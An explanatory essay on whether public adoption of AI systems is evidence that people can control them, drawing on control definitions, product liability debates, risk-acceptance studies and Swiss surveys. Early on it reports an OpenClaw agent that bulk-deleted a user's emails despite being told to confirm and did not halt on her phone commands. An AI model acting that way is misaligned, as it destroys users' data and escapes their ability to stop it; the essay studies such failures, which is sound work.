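# Can public acceptance of an AI system count as evidence that it is controllable?

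## What acceptance, control and evidence mean here

Public acceptance of an AI system means that people use it, say they approve of it, or put up with it. Control over an AI system means that people can direct it, correct it and stop it. Figures for acceptance are easy to find. For example, OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, said in July 2026 that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Evidence about control is harder to find, so people might infer control from the user numbers, on the assumption that a billion people would not keep using a system that nobody could control.

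OpenClaw, a much smaller product, shows why that step needs care. It is an AI agent, a program that takes actions, such as sending messages or changing files, as well as answering questions. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026), it came out in November 2025, runs on its owner's computer, and acts without waiting for a prompt. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* reports that it gained 60,000 stars, a sort of public bookmark, in 72 hours on the code-sharing site GitHub. Osawa and Drew, in *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, call it one of the fastest-growing open-source projects ever and say a group of volunteers still runs it.

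One of its users was Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend. She had tried OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks, and it had worked well enough to gain her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. In February 2026 she gave it access to her real inbox and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her mail in bulk. She ordered it to stop from her phone, but this had no effect, and she had to run to the computer to halt it. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

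The user had expert knowledge and weeks of good experience with a popular system, but neither its popularity nor her experience had revealed that she could not stop it from her phone. To decide whether either was evidence about control at all, we first need to define control.

### From being in control to controlling an AI system

*On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2022) collects dozens of definitions of the "control problem", ranging from an AI that does the right thing to an AI that stays strictly under human control. These differ because a system can do the right thing for years while nobody has the power to make it do anything else. A user's satisfaction is mostly evidence of how the system behaves, rather than of whether anyone could change that behavior.

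In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even people who write at length about losing control rarely say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. On this view, nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun comes up whatever anyone does. A person who sets out to win a fair lottery isn't in control either, because nobody can win one reliably.

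They then give four requirements, and their favourite illustration is an office that someone wants to keep within two degrees of 20°C.

- **Goal setting.** The person (or firm, or government) must be able to set goals and to re-set them when circumstances change.
- **A working control loop.** Something has to sense the temperature, decide what to do about it and intervene, over and over.
- **Requisite variety.** This term comes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby and means enough capacity to counter whatever the surroundings bring. A heater that copes with mild weather and fails in a blizzard lacks it. So does a thermostat that takes one reading a year.
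- **Goal alignment.** The parts of the arrangement must pull in roughly the direction of the whole. A delivery company whose driver makes off with the parcels has lost control of its deliveries, even though the driver has perfect control of the truck.

Chin and colleagues' definition concerns people's control over what they care about, and it explicitly does not require humans to control AI systems. Humanity might keep control of its food supply, for example, without directly commanding the software involved. To apply the definition to a controllable AI system, we restrict the goals to those about what the system itself does, such as archiving certain emails, asking before deleting, or stopping immediately. The four requirements then become conditions on the people responsible for the system. They must be able to tell it what to do and change their minds, to see what it is doing and intervene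 effectively, and to do so fast enough even when conditions are bad, while whatever the system works towards stays close to what they asked for. In short, an AI system is controllable when the people responsible for it can set its goals, see what it does, correct it and stop it, reliably and also when it matters most, as in the blizzard example.

In Yue's case, the intervention failed. She had set a goal, could see on her phone that things were going wrong, and decided at once what to do. But her messages had no effect, and going on foot, which did work, was too slow for the rate of deletion. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports Yue's own verdict that she had made a "rookie mistake": the real inbox was too large for the safeguards that had worked on the small test inbox. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects". An agent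 that runs short of working memory condenses the earlier conversation and can lose an instruction like "check with me".

An older, less demanding definition comes from Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger, who say "controllable AI" needs a way to detect that a system has strayed too far from its intended behaviour, and a way to recalibrate it or shut it down. They don't require an explanation of how the system reaches its results, just as people can notice a digestive problem without understanding digestion. That seems right, and it keeps the standard for control achievable. But the definition doesn't specify how quickly a shutdown must work or where it must be possible to trigger it from, and these two problems were most of what went wrong for Yue. Reading the log afterwards would not have helped either. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) distinguishes control from the review of past actions,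 which doesn't change any outputs.

### Whose control, and at what level

Chin and colleagues treat control as always relative to a person or group and to a level of goals. Whether "we" can control an AI system therefore depends partly on who "we" are, since its maker may well be able to control it even if its users cannot.

They cite a case from early 2026, when Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly after Anthropic updated its model Claude. She wrote that her team put in the same effort as before, but the model made 80 times as many requests and produced worse results. Anthropic could change the model, while the team that had built its work around it could protest or leave. But Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026) argue in *Taming artificial intelligence* that systems that adapt by themselves reduce control even for the experts who create them.

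The public has different, slower means of control. Ahmed recalls that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing "undressed" images of women and girls until the threat of government action brought a change. The public had some control over Grok, but it came through governments and after the damage. Sometimes a stranger has the most control. Krebs on Security reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose control panel was open to the internet. Anyone who got in could collect the owner's passwords and filter what the owner saw.

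Whether an AI system is under control can depend on the level considered. Chin and colleagues discuss Klarna, a payments company that in 2024 gave two thirds of its customer-service chats to an AI assistant. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month and settled routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Klarna was getting what it wanted in single routine chats, but not in customer service as a whole. Quality fell, especially in unusual cases, and the company later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring people again. This can be described as a loss of control or as a successful correction, and each description is true at a different level.

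### Use, approval and toleration

Acceptance also needs taking apart, because the people who accept a system in one way may know things about it that other people don't.

Use, or adoption, means that people or firms buy a system, use it and keep using it. Some users are more committed than others. By December 2026 ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, so perhaps one user in twelve thought it worth paying for. Counts of use can also include people who never chose the system. Krebs on Security describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant, that put OpenClaw on thousands of systems without their owners' consent, and a count of installations would have included all of those owners as new adopters.

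Stated approval is what people say in a survey or a review, or perhaps with a star on GitHub. It can move in the opposite direction from use. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reports that the app set this record as sentiment about AI was getting worse. The comparison is a bit loose, since a person can dislike AI in general and still like ChatGPT, but it is enough to show that use and stated approval can't stand in for each other.

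Toleration is the least demanding kind of acceptance. People neither use the system nor endorse it, but they don't act against it. For example, someone who walks past a police camera with live facial recognition tolerates it, perhaps without knowing it is there. Toleration can also end abruptly. Chin and colleagues mention that errors in such systems led to wrongful arrests and that authorities in some places halted their use.

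Regular users have at least watched the system work, while people who merely tolerate it may never have seen it in use. If acceptance is evidence of control at all, it is presumably stronger evidence when it comes from people who have successfully corrected the system.

### Evidence and proof

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more probable when the claim is true than when the claim is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. Write *A* for the observation that many people have adopted a system, and *C* for the claim that the people responsible can control it:

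$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The numerator is the probability of wide adoption if the system is controllable, and the denominator is the probability of wide adoption if it isn't. Someone with prior odds on *C* should multiply them by this ratio after learning of the adoption. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio above 1 supports controllability, and a ratio below 1, which is possible in principle, counts against it. The denominator is the harder of the two to estimate. It is fairly easy to imagine why people would adopt a controllable system, but much less obvious how readily they would adopt an uncontrollable one if it were useful and the lack of control didn't show. Putting a number on that requires some account of why people adopt things.

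Wide adoption would be a sufficient criterion for control only if uncontrollable systems never became popular. OpenClaw is a counterexample, at least for the control that an owner has from her phone. This counterexample barely affects the weaker claim that adoption slightly raises the probability of control. To estimate how much more often controllable systems become popular than uncontrollable ones, one would need many systems, popular and obscure, and an independent check on which of them people could actually stop. A single incident can't supply this, particularly one that became famous because nearly ten million people viewed a post about it, since people rarely post about inboxes that are still intact.

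### Why product liability law is a guide, and where it stops

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for harm the product has caused. It varies between countries, and between states in the United States, but a claim usually depends on whether the product had a defect. Some defects are production errors that affect only some units, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect is a fault in the product's plan, so every unit made to that plan has it, including those that have given no trouble so far. Faults in AI systems tend to be design faults, because everyone who uses a given version of a model uses the same trained network, and any weakness in it is present in every copy on the day of release.

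The law is useful here because courts have long dealt with makers who point to their satisfied customers. Some courts ask whether a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer expects, and others ask whether its risks outweigh the cost of avoiding them. Buyers' opinions matter far more under the first test. Courts have also handled faults that no buyer could have noticed and injuries to people who had bought nothing. Claims over AI are now reaching the courts. Chin and colleagues cite a recent German ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Under that ruling, the company that designs and runs such a system is liable for damage from new statements the system generates. The case concerned false statements, and its outcome did not depend on whether anyone could control the system.

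A defect and a lack of control can each occur without the other. A power saw that starts and stops exactly when its operator presses the switch is controllable, but it can still have a defective design if it lacks a cheap guard that would save fingers. People can also lose control without anyone getting hurt. Chin and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat, which doesn't mean that the occupants freeze. Compensation law mostly applies only after an injury, so an agent that nobody can stop may run for years without coming before a court, and the absence of lawsuits would be very weak evidence that people could stop it.

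Courts also decide how much safety a maker owed to the people who got hurt. That is a judgement about what ought to happen, which a definition of control leaves out. Courts' reasoning about what buyers could and could not have known applies much better to questions of control. A court's inquiry is closest to an inquiry about control when the design is faulty because a control is missing, as in a factory press without an emergency stop, or an agent that takes orders from its owner's phone but cannot be halted from it.

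## The argument that people adopt only what they can control

A simple account of adoption is that people keep what works for them and get rid of what doesn't. If a system that nobody can control soon stops working for them, then wide adoption should be fairly good evidence that a system can be controlled.

Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent handle refunds, but the staff can't reliably direct or correct it. Sooner or later the agent refunds the wrong orders, or the same order twice, and the shop loses money. The owner notices by the time she does the month's books, and she either demands a fix or switches to another agent. Vendors who can fix the problem keep their customers, and the others go out of business. After a few years, most of the agents with many customers are ones that shops can control.

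The owner doesn't have to know anything about AI for this to work. She only has to read her bank statement, much as diners can close a restaurant with a broken fridge without seeing the kitchen. Wide use also tests a system in more situations than its maker could anticipate. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations may get past every test before release, but a system that holds a hundred million conversations a day will produce it about a hundred times a day. Vendors who expect all this have a reason to build in the controls before they sell anything.

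Klarna's decision to hire people again fits the argument fairly well, since the company itself had suffered from its assistant's poor work.

Nobody seems to have proposed public acceptance as a formal criterion of control. But more careful views about markets and AI can lead people to infer control from acceptance, and those views are worth understanding in full before anyone makes that inference.

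### Why poorly controlled AI might be bad business

One such view comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think of AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which people can and should keep under control. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they expect market forces to be the main cause of this change, because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They count many things as control, including audits, live monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a preset threshold, and designs that let people undo what the system has done. (An undo would have spared Yue most of her trouble.)

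They also think organisations adopt technology in steps, letting a system make important decisions only after it has performed reliably on less important ones. They imagine a robot that, sent to the store for paperclips "as quickly as possible", ignores traffic laws or steals to save time. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. If all adoption went like this, wide use in serious jobs would be strong evidence of control, since every system in such a job would have passed a series of tests first. But good performance at one step is evidence about the next only if the two are sufficiently alike. Yue followed roughly this procedure, and the safeguards that had worked on her test inbox failed on the real one.

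Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, leads the industry on safety. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively, had worse safety outcomes, and was about to close when they wrote. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell the unit. Tesla, whose critics often accuse it of using customers as beta testers, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and they left open how much that would harm the company. They believe safety helped cause commercial success in this industry and didn't merely accompany it.

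That may well be right, but it rests on four companies, and the outcome for one of them is undecided. A regulator, rather than customers, stopped Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor say that losing its licence, which only a regulator can take away, was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo. So the case is evidence of what customers and regulators achieve together, which makes it less useful for inferring control from customers' behaviour alone.

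Social media went differently. The algorithms that choose what appears in a feed are a kind of AI, and the companies arguably neglected their safety while competition from TikTok pushed them to rely on recommendations even more. Narayanan and Kapoor explain the difference mainly by attribution. After a crash, it is relatively easy to establish whether the car was at fault, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. If a teenager who spends hours on a feed becomes miserable, it is very hard to show that the feed was the cause, and even researchers disagree. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. They add that market failures are common without regulation because consumers find safety hard to assess. Steamboats and meatpacking had plenty of customers, yet Narayanan and Kapoor list them among the many industries in which companies raced to the bottom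 on safety.

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give its four theses in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative, but they expect its effects to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by its capabilities. They also want serious reform of institutions and a broad set of defenses against AI's risks, in which alignment is only one part and resilience, now the most neglected part, becomes central. Resilience was also their main policy recommendation in 2025, so this is not a retraction. But none of the four theses relies on buyers to keep AI under control, and anyone confident that the market would weed out uncontrollable systems would have less reason to worry about resilience.

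It would be unfair, then, to say that any of these three infers control from popularity. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that poorly controlled systems will tend not to make business sense, with regulation to fill the gaps. If no poorly controlled system ever made business sense, every system that did would be well controlled. If there are exceptions, how strongly a system's business success suggests that it is well controlled depends on how many exceptions there are and whether the tendency has had time to affect that system.

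### What buyers can find out

The refund agent's owner could drive out bad vendors because she could see their mistakes. Economists classify the qualities of goods by how easily buyers can judge them. Buyers can check a *search quality*, such as a coat's colour, before they pay. They discover an *experience quality*, such as the taste of tinned fish, only through use. They can't readily judge a *credence quality* even after use. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair still doesn't know whether it needed the repair. Phillip Nelson separated search from experience qualities in 1970, and Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities in 1973.

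Most products, including an AI agent for email, have qualities of all three kinds. Whether the agent has a stop button is a search quality. Whether it writes decent replies is an experience quality, which an afternoon's use will probably settle. Users can find out from experience whether the stop button works during a runaway deletion only if they have one, and hardly any do. For everyone else, whether the button works then is in practice a credence quality. More ordinary use doesn't change that, because getting well-written replies doesn't test the stop button.

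A user can test whether an agent stops on command by starting a harmless bulk job and ordering the agent to halt. The test takes a few minutes and turns a credence quality, which users have to take on trust, into an experience quality, which they can judge from use. An outside tester could run the same test for everybody and publish the results, as crash testers do for cars.

The argument seems to work for cars. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports that Volvo has been able to charge a premium, apparently because its cars did especially well in crash tests and had safety features that other makers lacked. So a market can reward a quality that buyers can't judge for themselves. But the evidence of safety then comes mainly from the crash tests, and someone who has read the results learns little more about a car's safety from the fact that it sells well.

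### How hard markets punish dangerous products

A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who study the economics of law, brought up Volvo while arguing that liability does too little good to justify its costs for many products, especially widely sold ones. One reason they give is that buyers and regulators already push makers towards safety. Their evidence includes large falls in sales. Tylenol, a painkiller, fell from 35% of its market to 5% in 1982 after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after an *E. coli* outbreak killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's sales fell by 69% after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated without warning.

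They also argue that popularity should strengthen this discipline. A fault in a popular drug or car can affect tens of thousands of people, so journalists and regulators want to know about it, whereas a dangerous space heater from a small local manufacturer might get a brief mention at most. Large firms also have more sales to lose and often a reputation to protect across several products. If this is right, a product that has stayed popular for years has survived more scrutiny than an obscure one, which makes its popularity somewhat better evidence.

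John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two professors of tort law, object in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that the sales figures are anecdotes. They point out that the Tylenol case involved criminal tampering, which is not a typical safety problem, and that knowledge of a danger takes time to spread. They give the example of Firestone's defective tyres, which probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the recall.

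Polinsky and Shavell also use Firestone, citing in a footnote a study which found that worldwide sales of its tyres immediately fell by half after the recall. Both sides can be right. Buyers punished Firestone severely, but only after they learned of the problem. In the years before that, anyone who took the company's healthy sales as a sign of safe tyres would have been wrong. Audi is an example of the opposite mistake. Polinsky and Shavell note that its cars may have had no mechanical fault, since a government study later blamed the drivers. A rumour can evidently drive buyers away from a sound product, so a lack of buyers isn't reliable evidence of a fault either.

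The complaint about anecdotes matters even more when we infer control from public acceptance than it did in the original dispute. To know how often an uncontrollable system would become popular anyway, we need to count the bad products that kept their buyers, and a list of products that lost their buyers leaves those out.

Polinsky and Shavell also cite statistics from a period when product lawsuits multiplied. Liability costs for makers of small aircraft grew about ninefold between the 1970s and the 1980s, but the rate of fatal accidents, which had been falling for years, then fell more slowly. John Graham found no detectable effect of liability on car deaths between 1950 and 1988. Lawsuits against makers of the vaccine for diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year to 217, but the vaccine stayed essentially the same. Polinsky and Shavell take this as support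 for their view that liability adds little to the safety that market forces and regulation already provide.

Goldberg and Zipursky answer that these studies measure the effect of replacing an older, milder form of liability with a stricter one, so they don't show how safe products would be if nobody could sue. They also doubt that market pressure on manufacturers is independent of the courts, since a lawsuit may uncover the story that frightens buyers away. In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell reply that they never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They add that their critics don't dispute the falls in sales, and that Graham, who also studied five car-safety problems in detail, found that liability wasn't necessary for the improvement in any of them.

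The statistics are weak evidence about buyers, whichever side is right. They concern the added effect of lawsuits, and a null result has more than one possible explanation. A vaccine that doesn't change despite 217 lawsuits a year may already be as safe as market pressure and regulators could make it, or nobody may have known how to improve it.

Safety and control also differ. Buyers avoided Tylenol, Odwalla and Audi after reports of death, illness or danger. When a system ignores its owner without causing harm, there is little to report, so the market can select for control only to the extent that a lack of control causes harm that buyers hear about.

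### The argument in numbers

The likelihood ratio makes it possible to see how much difference all this makes. Suppose that before looking at adoption we think a system is as likely to be controllable as not. With this even prior, the probability of control after learning that many people have adopted the system is

$$P(C \mid A) = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid C) + P(A \mid \text{not } C)}$$

where *C* again stands for control and *A* for wide adoption. All the probabilities below are invented, and only the arithmetic is real.

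The market argument looks plausible for refund agents. If a refund agent is equally likely to be controllable or uncontrollable, and 90% of controllable ones become popular but only 10% of uncontrollable ones do, because shops notice the missing money, then the probability that a popular one is controllable is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, up from 0.5.

People want a writing assistant, by contrast, for its prose, and if it occasionally ignores an instruction, they fix the text by hand and keep using it. If 90% of controllable assistants and 60% of the others become popular, and the prior probability that an assistant is controllable is 0.5, then the probability that a popular one is controllable is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. Adoption is therefore only weak evidence that a writing assistant is controllable.

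The ratio can also fall below 1, because control can make a product more expensive or slower to use. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* explains that extra safety raises a product's price and benefits consumers only if they value the safety more than the increase. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves actions without checking them or a less safe product wins. If buyers prefer an email agent that simply clears the inbox to one that asks before each deletion, adoption might be 60% for controllable agents and 90% for uncontrollable ones. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior probability that a popular agent is controllable is then 0.6 / 1.5 = 0.4, which makes popularity mild evidence against control.

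| Invented case | Adoption if controllable | Adoption if not | Likelihood ratio | Posterior from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Writing assistant | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Email agent | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The last column is for someone who starts out more sceptical. For that person, even the refund agent, despite its popularity, has nearly a one in three chance of being uncontrollable. The largest differences in the table come from how readily people adopt uncontrollable systems, while how readily they adopt controllable ones matters less.

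### When the argument works

Adoption can be as informative as it is with the refund agent only if nearly all uncontrollable systems fail to win many users or fail to keep them. Polinsky and Shavell accept that buyers react weakly, or perhaps not at all, when harms are small, rare, concealed, slow to appear or hard to trace to the product, and that buyers don't punish a firm for harm to strangers. Reversing these points and adding the shop owner's chance to switch gives five conditions under which uncontrollable systems will fail to win or keep users.

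1. Failures are visible. The shop owner sees money leave her account, but she wouldn't see the agent copy customer records to somewhere they don't belong. One system can have failures of both sorts. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases and also swamped doctors with false alerts. Any doctor on the ward could see the false alerts, but to count the missed cases someone had to compare the alerts with later diagnoses.
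2. They come soon, which here means before the system has become popular. Firestone's tyres met this condition far too late.
3. People can trace them to the system. This is where social media differs from cars.
4. The person who chose the system bears the cost. An oil spill ruins fishermen who may never have bought anything from the oil company, and its customers have no particular reason to leave.
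5. Buyers have an alternative, and it is easier to control. If all the refund agents on the market run on the same underlying model and share its faults, the owner can switch as often as she likes without making controllable agents any more common.

A failure that misses any one of these five conditions may cost the vendor nothing, and the conditions are harder to meet together than they look one at a time. Suppose that each holds for 80% of failures, independently of the others (another invented figure). All five then hold for 0.8⁵ of failures, or about a third. This matters less if the system fails often. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance that at least one in ten meets all five conditions is about 98%. A market can therefore be quite good at getting rid of systems that fail every week but poor at removing those that fail once, badly. The definition of control requires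 both kinds of reliability, since it includes the blizzard as well as the mild day.

The conditions also apply to each kind of failure separately, so a product can meet them for one failure but not another. If an email agent drafts replies in the wrong tone, its owner sees this at once, knows the cause and can try a competitor the same day. The fact that many people keep such an agent is therefore decent evidence that they can get it to write the way they want. It is much weaker evidence that they could stop it halfway through deleting their mail, because most of them have never had to try.

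## Why using a technology is not the same as accepting its risks

The argument from markets assumes that people who keep a product are content with it. Engineers and psychologists argued over much the same assumption in the 1970s, while trying to work out how much danger a society should tolerate from cars, aircraft and nuclear power.

### Reading acceptable risk off past behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr based a method on the assumption that people accept the risks of the technologies they use. He held that society reaches an acceptable balance of benefit and cost by trial and error. If that is true, an analyst doesn't need to ask people which risks they accept. The analyst can look up how many people an activity kills and how much people gain from it, and treat the current balance as one that society accepts. For example,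 Starr counted about four deaths a year for each conventional power station of a million kilowatts, and used that number as a standard for judging nuclear stations.

Otway and Cohen (1975) retrace Starr's calculations in *Revealed Preferences*. Starr began with miners, whose accident rates rose with roughly the third power of their wages. He then plotted the risk of death against the benefit in dollars for other activities, separating voluntary from involuntary ones, and saw the same relationship in both groups. On such a curve, an activity with twice the benefit carries eight times the risk.

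Starr's curve for voluntary risks lay about a thousand times higher than his curve for involuntary ones, so he concluded that people accept roughly that much more risk when they choose it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, illustrate the difference with skiing, which people choose, and food preservatives, which they mostly don't. Starr also noticed that as more people took up driving, its risk fell until it was close to the risk of dying from disease. He thought this level probably represented "a true societal judgement" of what was acceptable.

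Otway and Cohen refitted Starr's data and got different curves. They subtracted two dollars an hour from miners' pay, as the basic wage miners would earn even in a safe mine, and the relation between risk and the remaining pay became almost a straight line. The voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8 better than a power of 3. The involuntary curve rested on four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had no figure for its benefit. The other three points gave roughly a sixth power.

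These changes matter for the famous factor of a thousand. If both curves are cubic, the gap between them is the same at every level of benefit. With Otway and Cohen's exponents, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk depends on the benefit *B*:

$$\frac{R_{\text{voluntary}}}{R_{\text{involuntary}}} \propto \frac{B^{1.8}}{B^{6}} = B^{-4.2}$$

Doubling the benefit then shrinks the ratio by a factor of about 18, and the gap disappears where the curves cross. Moving a single data point would change the exponents, so Otway and Cohen didn't propose them as better laws. They thought that choice and personal control play an important part in which risks people accept, but that any estimate of how much they matter was speculative.

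The main problem, which better statistics would not have solved, is that accident records show what happened to people but not what they knew or wanted. Otway and Cohen point out that people act on the risks they perceive, often with poor information. They also note that disposable income grew about fourfold while car use grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving because they could afford to, whatever they thought of the danger.

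Some people also had no choice. Starr included the Vietnam War and found that its risk, spread over all of society, was not very different from the risk of disease. But a conscript's presence in Vietnam is hardly evidence that he accepted the risk. Starr recognized part of this difficulty when he warned that authorities or dogma can influence what the public accepts.

### What people said when researchers asked them

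Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and some of their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online in *What makes risk acceptable?*. Some participants judged only the benefits of each activity and others only the risks. They gave the lowest item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item twice as risky got a 20. Then all participants said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safe enough that it could be riskier, and by what factor its risk should change. The instructions defined an acceptable level of risk as one at which the benefits of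 more safety would not outweigh the drawbacks. Finally, participants rated nine characteristics of each risk, including how voluntary it was, how well the people exposed understood it, and how far they could avoid death through their own skill or care.

The participants thought most of the activities were too risky. They also saw little systematic relation between the activities' current risks and their benefits, which is hard to explain if society had already found a good balance. A relation appeared once the researchers adjusted each risk to the level participants said they would accept. So Starr seems to have been right that people will accept more risk for more benefit, but the risks they were living with did not follow that pattern. Slovic and colleagues infer that people were dissatisfied with how markets and regulators had balanced risks and benefits.

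Starr's method has one clear advantage over a questionnaire because, as Otway and Cohen say, it deals with decisions that people really made. Some people who tell a researcher that cars should be safer wouldn't pay more for a safer car. A few dozen members of a civic organisation also aren't a cross-section of the public, although Fox-Glassman and Weber found practically the same ranking of risks in a more varied American sample in 2013. The survey doesn't measure exactly how much safety people would buy, but it does show that they can go on living with a risk and still object to it.

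In the surveys, Slovic and colleagues report that familiarity, control, fairness and the potential for catastrophe seem to influence acceptance, as well as whether a risk is voluntary. They also report that people tend to see voluntary hazards as controllable and well understood. The preference for voluntary risks that Starr found may therefore partly be a preference for risks that people feel able to manage.

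If people accept what they feel they control, then acceptance is evidence that they feel in control, and that feeling is evidence of actual control if it is usually accurate. It probably is accurate for steering a bicycle, because the rider gets constant feedback. There is much less reason to think it is accurate for stopping an AI agent in an emergency, as Summer Yue found when she tried to stop an email agent she had trusted.

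### Acceptance, acceptability and control

Social acceptance is a fact about what people do or think, while ethical acceptability is a judgement about which risks it is right to take or impose. Starr's method inferred acceptability more or less directly from acceptance, and philosophers of technology have objected to that inference.

In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) argues that policymakers tend to focus on acceptance and so can miss ethical problems, particularly when risks cross borders or fall on later generations. Taebi's main example is a nuclear waste store shared by several countries. Suppose a town votes by a large majority to host one in return for money. The town has accepted the waste, but the waste will stay dangerous for thousands of years, and future residents will have had no vote.

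A public vote on a technology still matters, though. Adults who understand a risk to themselves have some right to take it, and a policy that overrides them needs a good reason. People who live with a technology may also know things about it that an ethicist doesn't. Taebi objects that ethical analysis usually leaves out the opinions of the people affected, so it lacks facts it needs.

Taebi proposes combining the two through wide reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People using it compare their moral judgements about particular cases with general principles and background theories, and revise whichever fits worst until they all support one another. The town's vote would count, but a principle about fairness to later generations could outweigh it. The method doesn't specify how much weight the vote should get, so two people could apply it carefully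 and still disagree about the waste.

Controllability is much more a question of fact. Deciding how quickly an AI agent must stop, and how often it may fail to, is partly a value judgement. Once people set that standard, a test can show whether the agent meets it, and public approval won't change the result. An argument from acceptance therefore needs a different extra premise for each conclusion.

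- **For acceptability:** the people who accept the risk understand it, could have refused it, and bear it themselves.
- **For controllability:** the people who accept the system would have noticed if nobody could control it, and would then have stopped accepting it.

A risk can be acceptable without being controllable, and the reverse is also possible. Off-piste skiers who understand avalanches can't control them, but most of us would say that they are entitled to take the risk. A government might have perfect control over software that censors its citizens' messages, but that would not make the censorship acceptable. Even when a user has read every warning and consents freely, her consent only makes it more acceptable to expose her to the risk and has no effect on whether the system's stop button works.

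### Swiss opinion before and after ChatGPT

Use and acceptance of AI have sometimes moved in opposite directions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys in Switzerland, one of 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and one of 1,488 in July and August 2023, both weighted to represent Swiss adults. ChatGPT came out between them, in November 2022.

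The questions covered seven decisions an AI system might make: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a therapy and releasing a prisoner. Respondents said how acceptable it would be for AI to make each decision, and how people and AI should share the work. The instructions were to think of systems in use today and their obvious successors, and to disregard Skynet, the computer that tries to wipe out humanity in the Terminator films.

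| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all for AI to decide | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Definitely acceptable for AI to decide | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| A human should decide, with advice from AI | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| AI can decide, but a human should always check | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| AI can decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

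Average acceptance fell significantly for at least four of the seven decisions. The small drops in support for AI advice and for AI deciding alone could be due to chance, but the rise in demand for purely human decisions is too large to be explained that way. Opinion also depended heavily on the decision. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans involved in the most serious decisions, such as releasing prisoners or ending a therapy.

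Meanwhile, many of the same people had started to use AI. ChatGPT didn't exist at the time of the first survey, but by the 2023 survey 45% of respondents had tried it, including 15% who used it regularly. The surveys show that use of AI can spread through a population while its acceptance of AI decisions falls, so counting users is a poor substitute for asking people what they accept. They don't show that people disliked the AI they were using, since someone can consistently let a chatbot rewrite a letter and object to one that releases prisoners. Two surveys also can't show that ChatGPT caused the fall in acceptance.

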